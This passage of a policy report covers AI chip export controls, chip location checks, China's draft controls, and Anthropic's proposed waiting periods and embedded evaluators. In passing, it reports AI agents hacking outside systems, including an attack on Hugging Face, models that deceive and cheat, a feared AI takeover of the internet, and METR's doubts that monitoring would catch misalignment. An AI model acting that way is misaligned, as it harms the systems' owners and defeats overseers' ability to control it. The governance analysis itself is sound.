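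"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data center or a group of linked data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would need 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to perform 10²⁵. A start-up in Shenzhen can therefore still rent a few hundred chips for experiments. A large company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers would have trouble training one model across them.

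Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will send them on to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian university may therefore have to wait for a licence to import a server that an American-owned company in Brazil can import without one. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. More general controls remain, such as those on exports that would help build weapons.

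People outside the government have little chance to contest these rules before they take effect. The export control law lets the bureau skip the usual notice and public comment, though it is taking comments on the November rule until January. The law also exempts the bureau's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, which leaves challengers with mainly constitutional claims. None of the rules has an end date or conditions for lifting it. They change with the president's priorities, which include relations with Beijing. When asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to a company suspected of diverting chips, Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

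### Smuggling and the compute gap

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Singapore's government investigated it over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis now says that its data shows restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reaching China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the 1.2 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, that would be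 about 1.25 million chips. The estimates cover different periods and there are no public records of smuggling, so neither deserves much confidence. But even 140,000 chips would be enough for several frontier training runs.

China's own chip production is a better test of the controls on equipment. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. It estimates that the Huawei site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei is held back because it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

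The controls probably explain much of this. Without them, Huawei could order chips from TSMC as Nvidia does, and Chinese factories could buy ASML's best machines. Those machines weigh well over 100 tonnes and need constant service from ASML, so smuggling one is impractical. But buyers can still deceive chip factories. Another Chinese company ordered large numbers of processor dies from TSMC, which did not know they would end up in Huawei's AI chips. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in China and other restricted countries to get past a factory's checks.

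Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash model handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Running a model is easier than training one because it needs much less communication between chips. DeepSeek's claim is therefore good evidence that China can serve customers without Nvidia, but weaker evidence that it can train the next frontier model without Nvidia.

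Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025, arguing that they had cost American companies much of the Chinese market and pushed China to develop its own chips faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Beijing's refusal to let in chips that Washington had approved supports his claim about China's chip development. Some of the best evidence for the controls comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

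Export controls have both left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have and given it a strong reason to stop depending on American suppliers. So far, the gap in what models can do is smaller than the gap in computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead is only about six months, because Chinese developers can read published research, learn from American models' answers and get more out of each chip. The shortage may matter more from now on, as a company's progress comes to depend on how many AI agents it can run.

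### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would make smuggling easier to detect by requiring exported AI chips to have some way to show whether they are still where they should be. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on equipment. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that all three were in the House's annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass.

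The simplest electronic check of a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could cover only 1,500 kilometres each way in that time. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

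A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer that way. He could instead extract the chip's secret key and leave a small device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. If he disconnected the chip, officials would know that it was missing but not where it was.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing.

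The Chip Security Act may not lead to electronic checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) argues that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, and says that nuclear inspectors use short notice for this reason. She is right, and requiring random visits would cost little more.

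Opponents worry about what else such a mechanism could do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20, a weaker chip made for China, could be tracked or switched off from abroad. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such function, and soon afterwards its chief security officer argued publicly that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a way to attack everyone who used the chips.

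The worry about surveillance is fairly weak if a location check reveals only that a chip in a data center is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, and not what the chip is computing or for whom. The worry would be stronger if the requirement covered gaming cards in people's homes, or if officials demanded exact locations and usage records. Remote disabling is much more dangerous, as the discussion of offline licensing showed, but a location check doesn't need it. A law can require location checks while forbidding any mechanism that lets an outsider stop a chip, slow it down or read its data, and can let independent engineers inspect the design. Foreign buyers might still suspect that the chips contain such a mechanism, and if they buy from Huawei instead, the United States will know less about where the world's AI chips are.

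### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. While the American rules mostly control hardware, where the United States leads, China's draft controls know-how and models, which Chinese developers have given away more freely than their American rivals.

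The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Exports of open-source technology would go through simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

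The effect of export controls on models depends heavily on how officials treat unpublished work. If a laboratory in Hangzhou needs a licence before it first publishes a model's weights, the government can block the release, however simple the procedure. This power might stop the release of a model that helps build weapons, but it could also be used to hold back a model because rivals would find it useful or because officials dislike its answers about Chinese politics. Universities around the world would also lose a good deal if approvals became slow, because they use Chinese open models that they can study and modify.

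### Foreign colleagues and published work

American export law can apply to a conversation inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or refugees, but an employer may need a licence before other foreign nationals can see the material.

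A Chinese doctoral student can train a model on her American university's H100s because using a controlled chip does not give her its designs. The bureau exempted deemed exports from the main AI chip controls of 2022 and 2023, although older controls on semiconductor technology still cover such exports. The burden therefore falls mostly on chip companies with foreign engineers rather than on people who study machine learning.

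Universities have a further protection. The export regulations don't cover published, unclassified technology or software, including material posted on a public website or presented at an open conference. They also exempt "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Some extra rules apply to encryption software. A professor who signs a contract letting a company veto publication can lose this research exemption, and a foreign student in the laboratory may then need a licence.

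Violating export controls can lead to prison. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to four years. The case fell under the stricter law on military technology, but universities know it well, and many would rather keep a foreign student off a project than risk a violation.

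Institutions sometimes restrict more than the law requires. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, though nobody had ordered it to. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

It is hard to say how much the chip controls have reduced collaboration between American and Chinese researchers. Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate in a decade. But that was during the pandemic and before the chip controls, and visa refusals and prosecutions of scientists had also made researchers cautious. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research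 and left out critical and emerging technologies.

The exemption for published work is the clearest protection against overreach in these rules, because it lets an academic publish a new training method without permission. It is also a serious gap if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A company needs permission to show a dangerous unpublished technique to one foreign employee, but not to post the same technique online. The draft treaty discussed earlier would close that gap by making some publications illegal, but it would do much more harm to science.

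### Slowing a rival and reducing catastrophic risk

Keeping chips from Chinese companies slows a rival but does not limit what American companies train. It reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it makes the world as a whole safer. The January rule refers to keeping America's "technological superiority". The November rule also refers to weapons of mass destruction, but as something a hostile government might build with AI rather than as a danger from AI in general.

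| Control | Effect on a rival | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Large, and hard to evade | Indirect: keeps chip production among a few firms that a treaty could monitor |
| Limits on chip sales | Moderate, weakened by smuggling and licences | Depends on what the leader does with its lead |
| Licences for rented chips | Moderate, once enforced | Small: data centers have to know who their large customers are |
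| Location checks | Make the sales limits harder to evade | Potentially useful for verifying a later agreement |
| Licences for model weights (repealed) | Deny a rival a finished model | Direct, if licences require good security; none for open models |
| Deemed-export licences | Slow the spread of chip-making skills | Little |
| China's draft controls | Keep Chinese technology from competitors | Direct only if officials screen models for dangerous abilities |

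The best argument that slowing a rival makes everyone safer is the case for a surgical pause, which holds that a longer lead gives American companies more time for safety work. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, has long been among the strongest supporters of chip controls. But the argument works only if someone uses the lead to slow down, and no US export rule requires that. A government that treats AI as a race may see a longer lead as a reason to continue at the same pace.

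Controls can also make a later agreement harder if they lead China to make its own chips. Foreign inspectors could count every chip China buys from TSMC's customers at the factories that make them, but they would need Beijing's permission to inspect factories in China. On the other hand, relaxing the controls would be worth a great deal to China, so the United States could offer to do so in exchange for inspections or a limit on training. Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI incidents, and it had already approved most of those 879,000 chips without getting any limit on AI development in return.

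Before licensing the export of 10,000 chips, officials could also require the buyer to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The conditions in the January rule cover supply, chip performance, customers and the security of the building, but they don't require the buyer to disclose what it plans to train or how it will check that the result is safe.

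## Anthropic's waiting period and the White House accord

American export rules don't limit what American companies can train. In 2026 several of these companies said they wanted to slow down, and by the end of November Anthropic had set specific delays. It would wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to help build later ones, and it had postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Two months earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord on safety controls, which contained no provision for slowing down.

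### How the companies came to propose a slowdown

Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, asked only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, in the sentence that Scientific American quoted. Anthropic expected to use that option if other leading developers also slowed or paused and everyone could verify it. A pause by one company, it wrote, could start immediately but would mostly change which company was in the lead. Many people thought Anthropic had asked for more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to go public.

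On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet by hijacking the computers on it. Amodei proposed three steps:

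1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government help, because competition law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

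Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

None of this meant halting training. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who had signed the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" appeal in July, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown that would limit acceleration but leave the pace "still much faster than even today's rate". Amodei would spend the time gained on alignment research, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He compares studying the models of 2023 to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems in them.

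*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the plan within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and officials in Washington called the plan a hoax. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the call was gaining support. Agreeing with Amodei required little of the other companies, though, because the plan bound only Anthropic for the time being.

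### Four layers of control, none of them compulsory

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September together with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

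- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any attempt to hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

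Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, since an outside auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company hands over could plausibly satisfy the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would bring it business, but the question is fair, since Enron chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen.

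The internal layers have a different weakness, which is that executives can dismiss safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had done this months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people doing something like the second layer's work. A board committee would help only if such warnings reached it without going through those executives.

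Voluntary promises can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives customers about its practices, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, so it would risk a lawsuit if it announced a safety measure and quietly dropped it.

### What Anthropic promised in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. According to Parekh's summary, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block both releases and internal training. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and wait before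 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability until their safety and security had improved to match.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Ongoing, employee-like access for an outside team | No end date |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | After training a model that advances the frontier, no use of it in research to make future models more capable | After 14 days; the policy is an experiment |
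| Pretraining delay | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January at the earliest | After at least six weeks, longer if needed |
| Release pause | Anthropic | No general release of new frontier models | When its filters against misuse improve |
| White House accord | Six signatories, morally | Four layers of controls and audits | No end date |
| Proposed legal wait | Companies at or near the frontier | As the 14-day wait, for 60 to 90 days at first | At the set date, unless an agency extends it |

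Anthropic delayed the training run mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. These transfers could slow capability research more than the 14-day wait does.

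Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's passages on the two waits in full. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the other is what he calls "full RSI", in which people play no part at all, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. The wait is his way of drawing a line between the two without banning either research or coding tools. (California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement aims at the same activity.)

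Anthropic itself decides whether a model "advances the frontier", and under the proposed law someone would have to decide when a model's capabilities were "significantly greater". A company could avoid either test by making many small improvements instead of one large one. The 14 days begin "after training", so it is unclear whether engineers may use a saved version of the model before training is finished.

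Both waits allow safety and security work to continue. That is sensible because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults, but researchers often cannot say in advance whether they are doing safety work or capabilities work. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A method like this helps people control advanced AI, but it may also help a company train better models, and the exemption would still cover it.

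The proposed law would restrict only a few companies and leave scientists free to study and publish what they liked. The main risk of overreach is that the agency could use its discretion to lengthen the wait substantially. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An official with similar discretion over the waiting period could stop a disfavoured company from using its best model in its own research for a year. Congress could guard against this by requiring a published reason for each extension, a quick appeal and a maximum length.

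### A 180-day generation

Suppose a company takes 180 days to get from one leading model to the next when its researchers can use the newest model throughout. If all capability research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen that time by 8% and a 90-day wait by 50%. These are upper limits, because researchers would carry on with the older model. If they work at a fraction *f* of the speed the new model would allow, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w*(1 − *f*) days.

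| Speed with the older model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops (*f* = 0) | 194 days (+8%) | 240 days (+33%) | 270 days (+50%) |
| Half the speed (*f* = 0.5) | 187 days (+4%) | 210 days (+17%) | 225 days (+25%) |
| Four-fifths of the speed (*f* = 0.8) | 183 days (+2%) | 192 days (+7%) | 198 days (+10%) |

Anthropic's figures give mixed evidence about *f*. In the test of research judgement described earlier, the best model of November 2025 scored 51%, against 64% for the best model of April 2026, so on that measure the older model was not far behind. In another test, models had to make a small training program run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, roughly a fourfold gain every half-year. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real gain in training speed, but the result suggests that an older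 model would be a poor substitute for some narrow tasks.

A fixed wait would slow companies more as their model generations became shorter. If AI cut a generation to 60 days, a 14-day wait could lengthen it by up to 23%, and a 60-day wait could double it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait would slow companies little at today's pace and much more if self-improvement greatly sped up development.

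Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay exceeds a single wait because every new AI model has to wait, but it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the explanation for why they are so low is more reliable, which is that research continues with an AI model that is only slightly behind.

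The six-week training delay looks larger by the same measure, at 23% of a 180-day generation. But it happens once, and researchers can use the time to improve the methods they will use when training starts.

### "14 days!"

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world, and that nothing advances during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 more days. He considers both assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's 37 days suggest that he is right about the second.

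Häggström objects even more to the condition on the longer wait, which is that Anthropic wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone but will not adopt that wait alone. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against this idea, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have replied to Alexander.

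Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. That promise is hard to rely on because he doesn't name a finding that would change Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, rather than arguing for it.

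Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that the proposals fall short, but for a more practical reason. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

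The two critics are right that neither wait would add years. A wait could still be useful because it allows time to test a new model before a company uses it in its own research. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, so two weeks is enough for a modest investigation. But a 14-day wait would probably not have prevented that attack, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and the wait covers only research meant to improve future models.

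### Rivals at home and in China

People who see AI as a race think even a short wait is too long. Amodei concedes that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait stopped research entirely, the wait for one model generation would use up half of a six-month lead. If researchers could work at four-fifths of their normal speed with the older model, the wait would set them back 18 days.

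He would address the domestic half of this objection by binding every frontier company by law, and the Chinese half by keeping export controls tight while seeking an agreement. Both parts of the China plan are in some doubt, because Washington has approved large sales of chips to China, and Trump has rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. The wait could still work without China's cooperation if the delay is weeks rather than months, but a long extension by the agency probably could not.

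Investors do not seem to have expected much harm. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Other opponents suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit itself. The September essay acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", and Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators are better examples of such rules than the waiting period. A company would face these requirements just as it became a serious competitor, and Google or Anthropic could pay for them much more easily. The waiting period would help a start-up well behind the frontier catch up, because the start-up would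 not have to wait.

Anthropic gave its critics more material when a federal bill text it had drafted leaked, because the text contained broad language overriding state rules. On 7 December Amodei conceded that those clauses went too far and that the document should not have looked like a finished bill, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he promised that Anthropic would support bills containing his five elements. It will soon be easy to check whether Anthropic keeps that promise, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes, and several bills are waiting.

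### What an evaluator can see

The waits are only useful if someone can tell what a new model might do. Anthropic concluded in its risk report covering July 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that conclusion in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

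A conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability does not apply to a more capable model. Each generation therefore needs a new assessment before the company uses it to develop its successor. The need for that assessment is a better argument for a waiting period than the few weeks of delay it adds to the race.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Amodei had admitted the underlying problem in September, when he said of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger Brittney Ball quotes this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) and takes it as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete.

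Embedded evaluators are supposed to fix this. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors work alongside employees, and names METR as one suitable group. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though METR's bluntness in October suggests that this has not silenced METR.

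Banking also shows that access is not enough. American regulators kept examiners inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. One regulator's 2017 review of its own work found that its staff had known by 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. AI evaluators need the right to keep investigating when the company wants them to stop, and somebody needs the power to act on what they find. Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary invitation, but the law Amodei proposes would remove that option and let government or licensed testers block a model.

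### When slowing down together is illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. They do not accept public safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. The government has also challenged an alleged agreement to slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

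Anthropic can therefore adopt a 14-day wait by itself, and OpenAI can copy it. But if the two companies agreed with each other to wait 90 days, they would take a serious legal risk.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

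Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the subscribers need more than similar statements. They must offer facts suggesting that the companies agreed with each other, rather than reacted in the same way to the same events. The attack on Hugging Face gave each company its own reason to talk about slowing down. Antitrust law also allows companies to lobby together for a law that would restrict competition, and much of what Amodei wants is legislation. The subscribers would also have to show that they were harmed, which is hard to do within a week.

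Some of Anthropic's public statements could be quoted against it. In June it said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, got into trouble for a similar public offer. In 2004 its head told investors how the company would price if its only rival went along. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. But only the FTC can bring a case over an invitation alone, while customers who sue must show that the companies reached an agreement.

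Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of it need not, as Altman said, because companies can usually share testing methods and warn one another about dangerous behaviour without limiting what anyone sells. The meetings planned under the White House accord could be kept to that kind of work. However, companies would need a waiver to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI. Trump's signature would not protect such an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that encouragement from federal officials did not excuse oil companies that had acted together to keep prices up.

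Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since an exemption that let a few companies agree on the pace of new models might also cover an agreement to hold back cheaper ones. Guidance wouldn't fully protect companies, though, because the Justice Department can tell them in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan but can't stop their customers from suing.

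A waiting period required by law avoids most of this trouble. If Congress ordered each frontier company to wait 60 days, the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement with each other, and they wouldn't need to meet to decide how long to wait.

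## Encryption research: restrictions in the 1990s and in 2026

A law that makes companies wait before using a new model regulates what they do with their own computers. American law protects publishing much more strongly than such use. The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block speech before it is published.

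Several of the leading cases on security and scientific publishing concern encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Foreign armies also use it to protect messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is tasked with reading. In the 1990s the American government tried to control who could publish encryption software, but it largely gave up in 2000. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption.

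### Software on the munitions list

Until the end of 1996, the State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Anyone exporting it needed a licence, and posting a program on the internet counted as export because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government let people export hash functions, which produce fingerprints of data, and Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn one into an encryption system. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the next year a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

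President Clinton then moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence rule but exempted printed matter. People could therefore export encryption code in a book without the licence they needed to export the same code on a disk.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore treated the licence rule as a prior restraint on scientific speech, and found its safeguards inadequate. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would harm national security or foreign policy, and could refer a case to the president with no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The Supreme Court had required much stronger safeguards for film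 censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and the burden of proof on the censor.

The majority left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The dissenting judge thought that even source code was mainly a tool for encrypting messages, and that a rule about exporting it was therefore not aimed at ideas.

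In September, less than five months after the ruling, the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the case in 2003, after officials said they had no plans to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, so it is a mistake to cite *Bernstein* as having settled that code is speech.

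*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code but needed a licence for most of the programs. A trial judge ruled against him because the code was functional. The appeals court reversed the ruling, calling source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" and comparing it to a musical score, which communicates to musicians even though most people can't read it.

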